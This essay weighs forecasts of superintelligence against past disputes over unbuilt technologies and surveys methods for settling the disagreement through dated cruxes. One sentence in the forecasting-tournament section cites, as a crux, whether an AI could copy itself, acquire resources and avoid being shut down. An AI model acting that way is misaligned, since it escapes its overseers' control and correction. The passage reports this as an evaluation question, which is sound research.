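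That calculation took about thirty steps. If each had one chance in ten thousand of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk. The argument did have a flaw, though its conclusion was apparently right. After the American collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that an observation selection effect, like the one in the argument from evolution, makes the Earth's survival poor evidence of safety. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

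The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made a stronger case for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it produced should evaporate at once. Any that did not evaporate should keep their electric charge, so those produced by cosmic rays would be as dangerous as the collider's. If physicists were wrong about both points, any black holes that could quickly consume the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this design because the case still stands if one part fails. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Nobody can be that certain of an argument, so nearly all the remaining risk would come from a mistake in the case.

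Ord and colleagues then calculated how small the risk would have to be if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. In a world of 6.5 billion people, the risk of disaster from a flawed safety case would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15 per cent. They said nobody had justified a figure that low and that the safety report should not settle the question.

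The weakest part of Ord and colleagues' argument is its estimate of the chance of disaster if the safety case is flawed. A mistake in an engineer's proof that a bridge is safe does not make the bridge likely to fall. Many physicists would put the chance far below 0.15 per cent, but that figure is itself a prior and depends on a reference class. Ord and colleagues accept that people need not worry about dropping a pencil, because there is no plausible way it could destroy the world and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The collider has been running since 2009 without disaster, but the Earth would almost certainly have survived even if the risk were one in a thousand.

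In 2017 Dubhashi said sarcastically that, besides the danger from AI, he also ignored the chance of a black hole at CERN destroying the world. Häggström answered that physicists had published a detailed case for the collider's safety, while people who dismissed the danger from AI had only a hunch. A sceptic who calls the chance of superintelligence by 2100 negligible likewise needs an argument that rules it out, and has to allow for the chance that the argument is flawed. Van Rooij and colleagues offered such an argument, and Guerzhoy found a gap in it.

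The formula also limits how confident advocates can be. Suppose an advocate has an argument that, if sound, makes superintelligence 99 per cent likely by 2040. If she thinks there is a one in five chance that the argument is flawed, and would put the probability at 10 per cent without it, her estimate should be 81 per cent. A small chance of error hardly changes a moderate estimate such as 30 per cent.

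### Who gains from the claim

Some critics ask who gains when people believe that superintelligence is coming. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, notes that the loudest warnings about it often come from the people building it. He argues that these warnings attract investment, make company leaders seem indispensable and distract from present harms, such as software that monitors warehouse workers. He calls one part of this "the manufacture of inevitability". A forecast of human-level AI in five to twenty years, for instance, is near enough to justify spending now but far enough away to postpone accountability. A column in ITWeb similarly argues that if people come to see AI as unstoppable, questions about cost and evidence start to sound like resistance to progress.

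Accusations of this kind come from every side. Fisher and Severini quote Andreessen, an AI investor, who divides those who fear AI into naive ideologues and opportunists who would profit from regulation that keeps out competitors. They also cite two critics of the industry, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace optimism about AI to an ideology friendly to authoritarianism. Sceptics can have motives too, since an investor may want to avoid regulation and a researcher may have spent a career on a rival method.

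In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tested part of the argument by setting out its premises. They found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the surge in AI investment, and thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. They also pointed out that many signatories of a 2023 statement on extinction risk were academics and others without a company's interests. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, so a critic could question his motives as well, but would still have to show what was wrong with the reasoning.

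A motive affects how far a person's word can be trusted. If a company would announce that superintelligence is near whether or not it was, the announcement should neither raise nor lower a listener's estimate of the odds. Motive therefore matters most where outsiders have to trust a company, as with the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's published assessment. It matters very little for the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, because volunteers could check the files themselves.

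O'Sullivan treats both promises and warnings from AI companies as serving their interests. He may be right, but then nothing the companies say can help show whether superintelligence is coming. He also argues that predictions of superintelligence partly fulfil themselves by drawing money and researchers towards building it. If so, and if superintelligence is reachable at all, the hype he criticises makes it more likely. His case is stronger against the claim that superintelligence is "inevitable", because people choose what to fund and could choose differently. He says his own proposals, such as giving workers a say over the software that manages them, do not depend on whether superintelligence arrives.

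### Using unreliable probabilities

Governments have to decide what to do before anybody can settle these arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should disregard estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Forecasters have no suitable reference class of past cases on which to base such an estimate. They also have no theory of technological progress comparable to the one astronomers use to extrapolate from frequent small asteroid impacts to rare large ones. That leaves only their own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

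In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent. A good record on other questions cannot show whose estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with an imagined forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never reports a figure below 1 per cent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that she was worse than a forecaster who always reported the true figure.

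Their objection applies to superintelligence as well as extinction, because one of their main reasons for calling the estimates unreliable is the uncertainty about whether people can develop superintelligence. They add that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Those who want restrictions must therefore justify their estimates. This is a reasonable principle of government, but like the rule in a criminal trial, it gives no reason to think the probability is low.

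Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that everybody who takes a position on AI policy makes forecasts, with or without numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented under their essay that the policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

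A simple calculation shows when the unreliability matters. If a measure costs C and would reduce the probability of a loss L by a fraction r, it is worth its cost when the probability p satisfies

p > C / (r × L)

A safety measure that cost $1 billion and cut the probability of a $10 trillion loss by a tenth would be worthwhile if that probability was above 0.1 per cent. Officials whose estimates ranged as widely as those of the middle half of the AI experts, from 0.25 to 12 per cent, could all support it. If a restriction on AI development cost $500 billion and halved the probability of the same loss, the threshold would be 10 per cent, and the same officials would disagree about whether it was worthwhile. The method fails if somebody treats the loss as infinite, which Narayanan and Kapoor rightly warn against, because any probability above zero would then justify any expense.

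Their argument therefore supports caution about the $500 billion restriction but gives little reason to reject the $1 billion measure. A government that rejected that measure because of its cost would be acting as if the probability were below one in a thousand, and would have to justify that estimate too.

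## Earlier disputes about things not yet built

Officials who need a starting estimate for superintelligence could look at earlier disputes about technologies that nobody had built yet. Four well-documented disputes concerned aeroplanes, atomic energy, whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and machines that would build objects molecule by molecule.

### Heavier-than-air flight

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known astronomers in the United States, argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901) that a machine able to carry even one person from place to place would require "some new metal or some new force". His main argument was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. He concluded that the smallest machine would fly first, and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

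The scaling law is correct, but lift depends on speed as well as wing area:

lift ∝ wing area × speed²

A machine twice as large but the same shape can support its weight by flying about 41 per cent faster, which takes about 41 per cent more power per kilogram. The limit on size therefore depends on the engine's power-to-weight ratio, and petrol engines were improving quickly.

Newcomb also overlooked what others had done. In 1896 Samuel Langley's unmanned steam-powered model, which weighed about 11 kilograms, had flown roughly a kilometre. Otto Lilienthal had made some 2,000 glides before a crash killed him that year. Yet in October 1903 Newcomb asked how a pilot could ever stop, since a machine that lost its speed would fall (quoted in Futility Closet, *Second Thoughts*, 2024). Lilienthal had solved this by slowing down just above the ground.

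The Wright brothers flew eight weeks later, on December 17, in an aeroplane with a wooden frame, cloth wings and an engine of about 12 horsepower. In 1911 Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York in stages, in an aeroplane that used only known materials, machines and forces. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled that Newcomb had claimed to prove long flights impossible by those means.

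A well-informed person in October 1903 could have expected people to fly eventually without expecting it that year. Langley's full-sized machine had just fallen into the Potomac, and Wilbur Wright later admitted telling his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, from an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, says that anyone who bet against the Wrights because earlier inventors had fooled themselves would have lost. It recommends reasoning from physics and engineering instead. But the astronomer Simon Newcomb did reason from physics when he argued against flight, and he went wrong by treating one way of enlarging a machine as the only way and ignoring the gliders.

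### Energy from the atom

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good evidence from his own laboratory, where John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei the year before by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, far more than the proton carried, but at 250,000 volts only about one proton in a billion split a nucleus. The experimenters therefore put in roughly 15 million times as much energy as they got out.

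Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech and thought of a way round this. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron released two, each of those could split another nucleus, and nobody would have to supply more particles. When each reaction causes *k* further reactions on average, the number after *n* generations is

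*k*ⁿ

If *k* is 2, one reaction becomes more than 10²⁰ after 67 generations, but the chain dies out if *k* is below 1. Szilard did not know of any nucleus that would make *k* large enough to sustain the chain.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recounts how long it took to discover nuclear fission. Enrico Fermi's team had split uranium in 1934 but thought they had made heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken apart, but she had no proof and few people paid attention. Szilard lost hope, and on December 21, 1938, he wrote to the British Admiralty that there was no longer much reason to maintain his secret patent. That week in Berlin, Otto Hahn was finding that neutrons split uranium. After the news became public in January, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction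 within about a week.

Fermi's group started the first reactor in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech and four years after Hahn's discovery. Ord writes that many scientists at first doubted whether a bomb was worth pursuing, because separating the right kind of uranium would take a larger industry than anyone had ever built. At its peak, the American bomb project employed about one in every thousand people in the country.

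Rutherford was right about the method he had tested. In 1933 physicists knew that nuclei contained a great deal of energy, but they had known of the neutron for only about eighteen months. They had good evidence that nobody knew how to extract the energy, but not that it was foolish to look for a way. Nor could the evidence have supported a prediction of when someone would find one, since even Szilard, who had the right idea, came close to giving up in the week that Hahn made it practical.

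### Setting fire to the atmosphere

Edward Teller worried in 1942 that a fission bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. Each fusion would release energy, which might heat more air and spread the reaction around the world. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that Hans Bethe calculated that this was very unlikely, but that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The physicists tested the bomb in July 1945 without that measurement.

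Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report the following year. Hot air loses energy because its electrons give off X-rays, which escape through the cooler air around it. The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the air loses it. The report therefore calculated a safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

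As long as the ratio of energy lost to energy produced is above 1, the fusion reaction dies out. Where they lacked data, Konopinski and his colleagues chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They supposed, for example, that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they came close enough to touch, and that every fusion released as much usable energy as the most productive reaction.

Even so, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6. It reached that value at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees, whereas a bomb heats the air to only a few million. A large volume of air would also have to reach that temperature, or too much of the energy would escape. Heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius that much would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, compared with about one kilogram in the Trinity bomb. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the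 Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report as giving a further protection, which is that electrons in so large a volume would also lose energy by colliding with light.

Bethe described an independent check in an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online in 2020. He pointed out that the material around a bomb is much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, so nuclear reactions around the bomb must be less frequent than in stars, which burn slowly.

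Konopinski and his colleagues still called further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to make the missing measurements, and found that nitrogen fused less readily than the report had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would require a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and water with twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

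Before the test, a reasonable person could have thought ignition extremely unlikely, but should have allowed for a mistake in the calculation. The Castle Bravo designers were also experts in nuclear reactions, and they wrongly dismissed one involving lithium (FPRI, 2015). But they were off by a factor of two or three, and the margin against ignition at the temperatures a bomb produces in air was far larger.

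### Molecular assemblers

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecular assemblers, machines small enough to guide individual molecules into place. He expected them to build almost any structure that chemistry allows, including copies of themselves. The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, replied in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that nobody would ever build such a machine.

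Smalley began by calculating that an assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make a few tens of grams of anything. To be useful, it would have to copy itself. After sixty doublings, about 10¹⁸ assemblers could finish the same job in less than a millisecond.

He then gave two reasons why assemblers could not do this work. A chemical reaction involves several neighbouring atoms, so an assembler would need several "fingers" to control them all, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit in the space. The fingers would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to one and not come off.

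Drexler answered in open letters in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. He pointed out that living cells already contain molecular machines called ribosomes, which build proteins by bringing the right parts together. Smalley replied that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon chips. Drexler said his machines would instead use rigid arms to press reactive molecules against a surface. *Chemical & Engineering News* published the exchange that December, with neither man persuaded.

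Drexler called his method exploratory engineering. An exploratory engineer designs a machine that nobody can yet make and uses established physics to check whether it would work. She allows wide margins for whatever she can't calculate precisely. A design that passes shows that at least one such machine is possible, but not that anybody will find a way to build it.

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had done something similar for space travel in 1903. He showed how much speed a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

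speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses on the way up. Hydrogen burning in oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so nearly nine-tenths of the rocket's starting mass has to be propellant. Building such a rocket was difficult but not absurd. The calculation was sound long before anyone could build one, but it could not be used to predict that the first satellite would go up in 1957.

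Drexler could do some of the same for assemblers. Heat makes a tiny arm tremble, and the typical size of the movement is

√(*kT* / *s*)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the temperature and *s* the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre moves by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. So trembling need not prevent accurate placement. But this says nothing about whether the molecule on the arm will form the intended bond, which was Smalley's question.

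A panel of the US National Academies concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular assemblers would achieve, and recommended experiments. Researchers have since made some small molecular machines, including one built in 2013 by David Leigh's group in Manchester that joins three amino acids in a set order. Nobody has demonstrated a general assembler, but few laboratories have tried, so this does not prove Smalley right. In 2003 a fair observer could have rejected Smalley's claim that assemblers would never work, since cells show that molecular construction is possible, and still doubted that machines could build almost anything.

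### Disputes that people forget

Newcomb and Rutherford are famous partly because they were wrong. Newcomb's best-known remark, that flight by heavy machines is "utterly impossible", may not be his. Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* says it is always quoted without a source. Far fewer people remember that he wrote about rainmaking in the same 1901 article. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off explosives in the sky, and the public ridiculed the scientists who correctly thought this absurd.

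Many technologies with serious support have also failed to arrive on time. Between 1946 and 1961 the United States spent about $1 billion on nuclear-powered aircraft, then cancelled the work without flying one. In 1969 Wernher von Braun presented a plan to land people on Mars in 1982. The physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within twenty years. In 2022 a laboratory in California first got more energy out of a fusion target than its lasers delivered to it, but the lasers used about a hundred times as much energy as they delivered.

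A fairer way to judge forecasts is to score every item on a complete list. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that judges found fewer than half of these forecasts both correct and on time, but about 80 per cent of those about computers and communications. In 2018 Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti scored forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. These were fairly accurate overall, and again the forecasts about gathering and processing information did better than those about physical effects such as propulsion.

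Most of the successful forecasts were for cheaper, faster or more widespread versions of things that engineers already understood, so they may offer advocates only limited encouragement. Forecasts of human-level AI have a poor record, even though they were also about information processing. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence in 2019 and found that most old long-range forecasts were too vague to score or came without probabilities, so even the systematic studies are only a rough guide.

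Lists of forecasts also leave out whatever nobody thought of. Newcomb observed that a clever person asked in 1801 to imagine the coming century's inventions would probably have named the flying machine but not the railway, the telegraph or the telephone.

### How superintelligence compares

The table compares what people knew at the time of each dispute with what they know about superintelligence now. It includes fusion power as an example of a technology that is late.

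| Technology | Natural example | Theory that bounds the outcome | Partial versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, 1903 | Birds | For lift and weight, but not future engines | Gliders and powered models |
| Atomic energy, 1933 | Radioactivity, but no known chain reaction | For the energy in a nucleus, but not whether a chain could run | Single reactions |
| Atmospheric ignition, 1946 | Stars, which burn slowly | Yes, with a margin of safety | The first few fission bombs, but no measurements of nitrogen fusion |
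| Assemblers, 2003 | Ribosomes | For movement, but not for all the chemistry | Moving single atoms |
| Fusion power, 1955 | The Sun | Yes | Small experiments |
| Superintelligence, 2026 | The brain, but only up to the human level | No | Present AI systems |

The brain supports the possibility claim, as birds did for flight, but no animal is an example of superintelligence. This matters less than it may seem, because the lack of a known natural example does not show that something is impossible. Ceglowski, though a sceptic, grants that nothing in physics caps intelligence at the human level. He compares the brain to a cheetah, since people before engines might have thought that nothing on land could go faster, but a motorcycle can. Similarly, nobody in 1933 knew of a natural chain reaction in uranium, although several had run in what is now Gabon about two billion years ago. France's atomic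 energy commission discovered the traces in 1972.

Superintelligence compares worst with earlier unbuilt technologies on theory. Ceglowski opens his talk with the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and says physicists were confident it wouldn't because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly well understood. Nobody has comparable laws for intelligence. An engineer can't calculate from a model's design how good a scientist it will be, so exploratory engineering can't do for superintelligence what Tsiolkovsky did for rockets. Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computing power come closest, but they cover only the hardware and not the program.

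This weakens the sceptics' case too. A runaway fire and an intelligence explosion both depend on whether each step produces more than the next one needs. Nitrogen did not meet that condition, even on pessimistic assumptions. Davidson and Houlden's estimates for AI research range from falling short of it to meeting it, so they neither rule out an explosion nor establish one.

AI researchers can test partial versions of superintelligence much more thoroughly than physicists could test partial versions of a burning atmosphere. They can measure each new system before building the next, much as the Wrights learned to control gliders before adding an engine. But the Wrights knew what a successful flight would look like and roughly how much lift and power they still needed. AI researchers do not know how far the best current system is from superintelligence, or whether current systems can reveal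 the remaining difficulties.

Fusion power had a natural example, a good theory and decades of experiments, and it is still late. So even a technology that does well on all three points may take much longer than its supporters expect. These points help in judging whether people can eventually build something, but they are little help in predicting when.

Advocates can fairly cite Newcomb and Rutherford against anyone who argues that superintelligence is impossible because present methods have faults. They can also say that the wait may be short once somebody finds the missing idea, as it was after Hahn's discovery. But they cannot use the Wrights' success as evidence that their own project will succeed, because Newcomb was right that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is a bad inference.

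Sceptics can cite assemblers and fusion when an advocate uses a plausible design to predict a date. Atmospheric ignition helps their case less, because the physicists who dismissed that danger had first calculated the energy gains and losses. Sceptics would need a similar calculation to dismiss an intelligence explosion as confidently.

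## Turning the dispute into questions with dates

People who disagree about superintelligence cannot calculate an answer, as the physicists who dismissed atmospheric ignition could, but they can agree in advance on which observations would change their minds. They first look for a crux, a question whose answer would change at least one person's view. They then word the question so that both will agree on what the answer turned out to be, set a date for settling it, and write down how much each would change their view for either answer.

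Most points of disagreement are not cruxes. Koçak and colleagues compared arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast and separated root disagreements from derivative ones, which would disappear if the speakers settled the root. For example, two engineers may argue about whether superintelligence will exist by 2035 because they disagree about whether AI can keep speeding up research without more chips. The root can be hard to find because people often leave it out. Speakers on the podcast left out about a third of the causal claims and two-fifths of the definitions that their arguments needed.

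Even when both sides are honest, a prediction's wording can leave them disputing whether it came true. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the people worked in teams with simple software. Scott Alexander now reports that AI forecasters match or beat the best people on traditional questions. An advocate could call the prediction wrong, while Narayanan and Kapoor could ask whether the people had worked in teams and by how much they lost. To avoid this, the two sides would have needed to agree beforehand on the contest, the scoring rule and the winning margin.

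Suppose that an advocate gives superintelligence a 60 per cent chance by 2040 and a sceptic gives it 10 per cent. They agree to ask whether, by the end of 2028, an outside evaluator will report that a leading company is improving its AI at least four times as fast as in 2025. The advocate thinks there is an even chance of a yes, and the sceptic thinks there is one chance in ten. They record these figures:

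| | Advocate | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| If yes | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| If no | 40% | 7% | 33 points |

If *q* is the chance of a yes, the gap they should expect afterwards is

40*q* + 33(1 − *q*)

With *q* at 30 per cent, halfway between their estimates, this comes to 35 points, so the answer should remove about three-tenths of the disagreement. On average, each expects only the other's estimate to change. The advocate expects the sceptic to end up at 23 per cent, and the sceptic expects the advocate to end up at 44.

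### Twenty-two forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this method in 2023 with eleven specialists who worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in March 2024, reports the results. The two groups disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning roughly human extinction or a collapse of civilisation. The exercise therefore concerned the danger of advanced AI more than its arrival.

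The participants discussed one another's arguments and looked for questions that would have answers by 2030. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was and how high they would put the risk by 2100 if that answer came true. The institute scored each question on how far its answer should move a person's own forecast and on how much closer it should bring the two groups.

The groups hardly converged: the worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. Many participants did not attribute their change of mind to the discussions. One of the best near-term questions was whether METR or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

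Arithmetic explains part of this. A sceptic who starts at 0.12 per cent and raises her estimate tenfold has moved by about one percentage point. To bring her to 20 per cent, the evidence would have to favour catastrophe by about 200 to one. Most of the movement would therefore have to come from the worried group, but even if 2030 is uneventful, a disaster could still happen in 2060.

The two groups also expected much the same from AI over the next few years, so there were few near-term events they could bet against each other on. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important work by 2100. Much of their apparent dispute about whether AI would do great harm was about how soon it would. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or a severe fall in population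 or well-being, and the worried group gave 40 per cent.

The institute's later work gives little reason to expect better cruxes, since forecasters' short-term accuracy in its 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to their beliefs about the long-term risk. Its expert panel, which answers new questions at regular intervals, can at least show whether its members change their views when something they thought unlikely happens. Koçak and colleagues note that adversarial collaboration on AI risk has taken months and brought little convergence. They think identifying the disputed premises helps observers and policymakers more than the disputants.

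### What two opposing groups agreed on

In November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and others who wrote AI 2027 published a list of points of agreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. They used "strong AGI" to mean, roughly, AI at least as capable as people across all intellectual work. Both groups accepted that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI existed, but that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it soon. They expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion inside a company.

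Some of the other points are useful because they show which results would not settle the dispute. Both groups expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks soon, so another perfect score should not change either group's view. Both also thought that AI might go on failing at everyday tasks and that strong AGI might not arrive this decade, so an agent that botches a hotel booking in 2027 would not contradict AI 2027.

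They still disagree about dates and speed. Kokotajlo's group thinks strong AGI may be only years away and that superintelligence would soon follow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to spread over decades, because organisations have to rearrange their work around each new tool and people in many fields can learn only from slow experience in the real world. They also doubt that superior intelligence alone would bring much greater power.

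Williams puts the remaining disagreement in nearly the same place. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that self-improvement will be slower and superintelligence more uneven and less powerful than advocates expect, not that advocates are wrong about the direction of progress. If he is right, a good crux has to ask how fast AI will improve, since both sides already agree that it will keep improving.

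### Tests for superintelligence itself

A question about the pace of research gives only indirect evidence about superintelligence. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) propose a more direct test, which is to give an AI everything people knew before a great discovery and see whether it can make the discovery itself. Their main example is special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. They prefer physics and mathematics because experts in those fields can check whether two theories are equivalent even if they look different.

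The developers fix their system's design and training method. A committee names the discovery only after that, so that nobody can tune the system for it. The committee assembles a dataset that contains nothing from after the discovery, and the developers train the AI on it. Historians of science write questions that puzzled people at the time, such as how light behaves, without hinting at the answer or even that there is one. The AI may request the results of experiments, which a separate team supplies if scientists of the period could have carried them out at a reasonable cost. The test ends when the AI presents a theory or gives up.

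Benrimoh and colleagues think a pass would strongly indicate that machine superintelligence is possible, since the AI would have matched one of the greatest human insights. They do not think a failure would rule it out. People had written far less by 1905 than developers now use for training, so an AI might fail for lack of data and still make great discoveries when trained on today's text. A pass should therefore change sceptics' minds much more than a failure should change advocates' minds.

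The cut-off date is hard to choose. By the end of 1904 Hendrik Lorentz had published the central equations of special relativity and Henri Poincaré had stated a principle of relativity, so an AI with access to their work would start with much of the theory. A cut-off in 1886 would avoid that, but it would also exclude the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which failed to detect the Earth's motion through the medium that was supposed to carry light. Existing language models were trained on text about Einstein, so developers would have to train a new one just for the test.

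Benrimoh and colleagues also propose a second stage, in which the winning systems train on all current knowledge and work on unsolved problems. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis resembles this stage, because the answer could not have been in any model's training data. But Alpöge guided the work, and Riemann had already stated the conjecture, whereas Einstein also had to find the right concepts.

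Even ten discoveries in physics would say little about breadth. A direct test of Bostrom's definition would draw fields at random from a long list and compare the machine with the best people in each. If it were really better in only 90 per cent of fields, its chance of winning *n* comparisons in a row would be

0.9ⁿ

A machine that was better in only nine fields out of ten would have less than a 5 per cent chance of winning 29 comparisons in a row in randomly chosen fields, so 29 straight wins would be fairly good evidence that it was better in more than nine out of ten. Showing the same for 95 per cent of fields would take 59 straight wins. Nobody has run such a test, and in many fields the judges would disagree about who had won.

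### Anthropic's threshold

AI companies have also fixed some thresholds in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary safety rules, includes one for the automation of AI research. One of the two ways the company can meet it is by having models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five.

The other is "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect its AI to improve twice as fast as it would expect without much help from AI, and twice as fast as it ever has without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

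Anthropic illustrates doubling with a normal year in which training computation and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold, so their combined effect grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, an 81-fold increase. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity.

Whether Anthropic has crossed this line depends on which models are counted. In its August risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than twofold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. The public statement was accurate, but it gave readers little idea how close the company was to the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed it, though most of the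 researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its planned public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Cotra concluded from METR's new assessment and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already met it. On November 9, in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic said that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

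These statements are compatible because Cotra was judging progress that METR had already estimated, while Anthropic based its decision on forecasts. But as Zinner points out, the company has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. The announcement is more credible than a remark in an interview, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal liability. It is still weak evidence of how fast progress will be, because the forecasts behind it are secret.

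The first way of meeting the threshold is closer to human-level AI, at least in one kind of work. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing its researchers. The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs" that AI working entirely on its own will soon contribute more.

The threshold has been a better crux than most, because some people had stated their expectations beforehand. According to Mowshowitz, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected much acceleration. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up gave them good reason to change their minds. Mowshowitz, who had already expected something similar, says his view changed only slightly.

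### Six observations

The table lists observations that could move people on one side or both, and how matters stand at the end of 2026.

| Observation | What it would show | Claim | Who should move | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous problem that people had named in advance | AI can go beyond what experts have achieved where a program can check the answer | Reachability | Sceptics who expected machines to stop near the human level | Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis together |
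| AI doubles the pace of progress at a leading company | AI can substantially speed up its own development | Speed | Anyone who expected a small effect | METR estimates about twofold at Anthropic, but most of the evidence is secret |
| The pace doubles again by the end of 2028, with no faster growth in chips | The acceleration may be feeding itself | Speed | Sceptics if it happens, advocates if it doesn't | Too early to tell |
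| Agents finish 80% of day-long research tasks without help, on a stable mix of tasks | Progress on benchmarks carries over to real work | Date | Sceptics if it happens soon, advocates with early dates if it doesn't | OpenAI reports 35% for tasks of 4 to 8 hours, on a changing mix |
| An AI passes the Einstein Test | AI can find new concepts as well as proofs | Reachability | Sceptics if it passes, advocates slightly if it fails | No known pass |
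| The best AI barely improves for two years, although companies use more computing | Present methods are close to a limit | Date | Advocates with early dates | No sign of it |

None of the six questions is mainly about whether superintelligence is possible, because most sceptics already accept that it is. The second doubling would be more informative than the first, because an intelligence explosion requires the pace of progress to keep rising.

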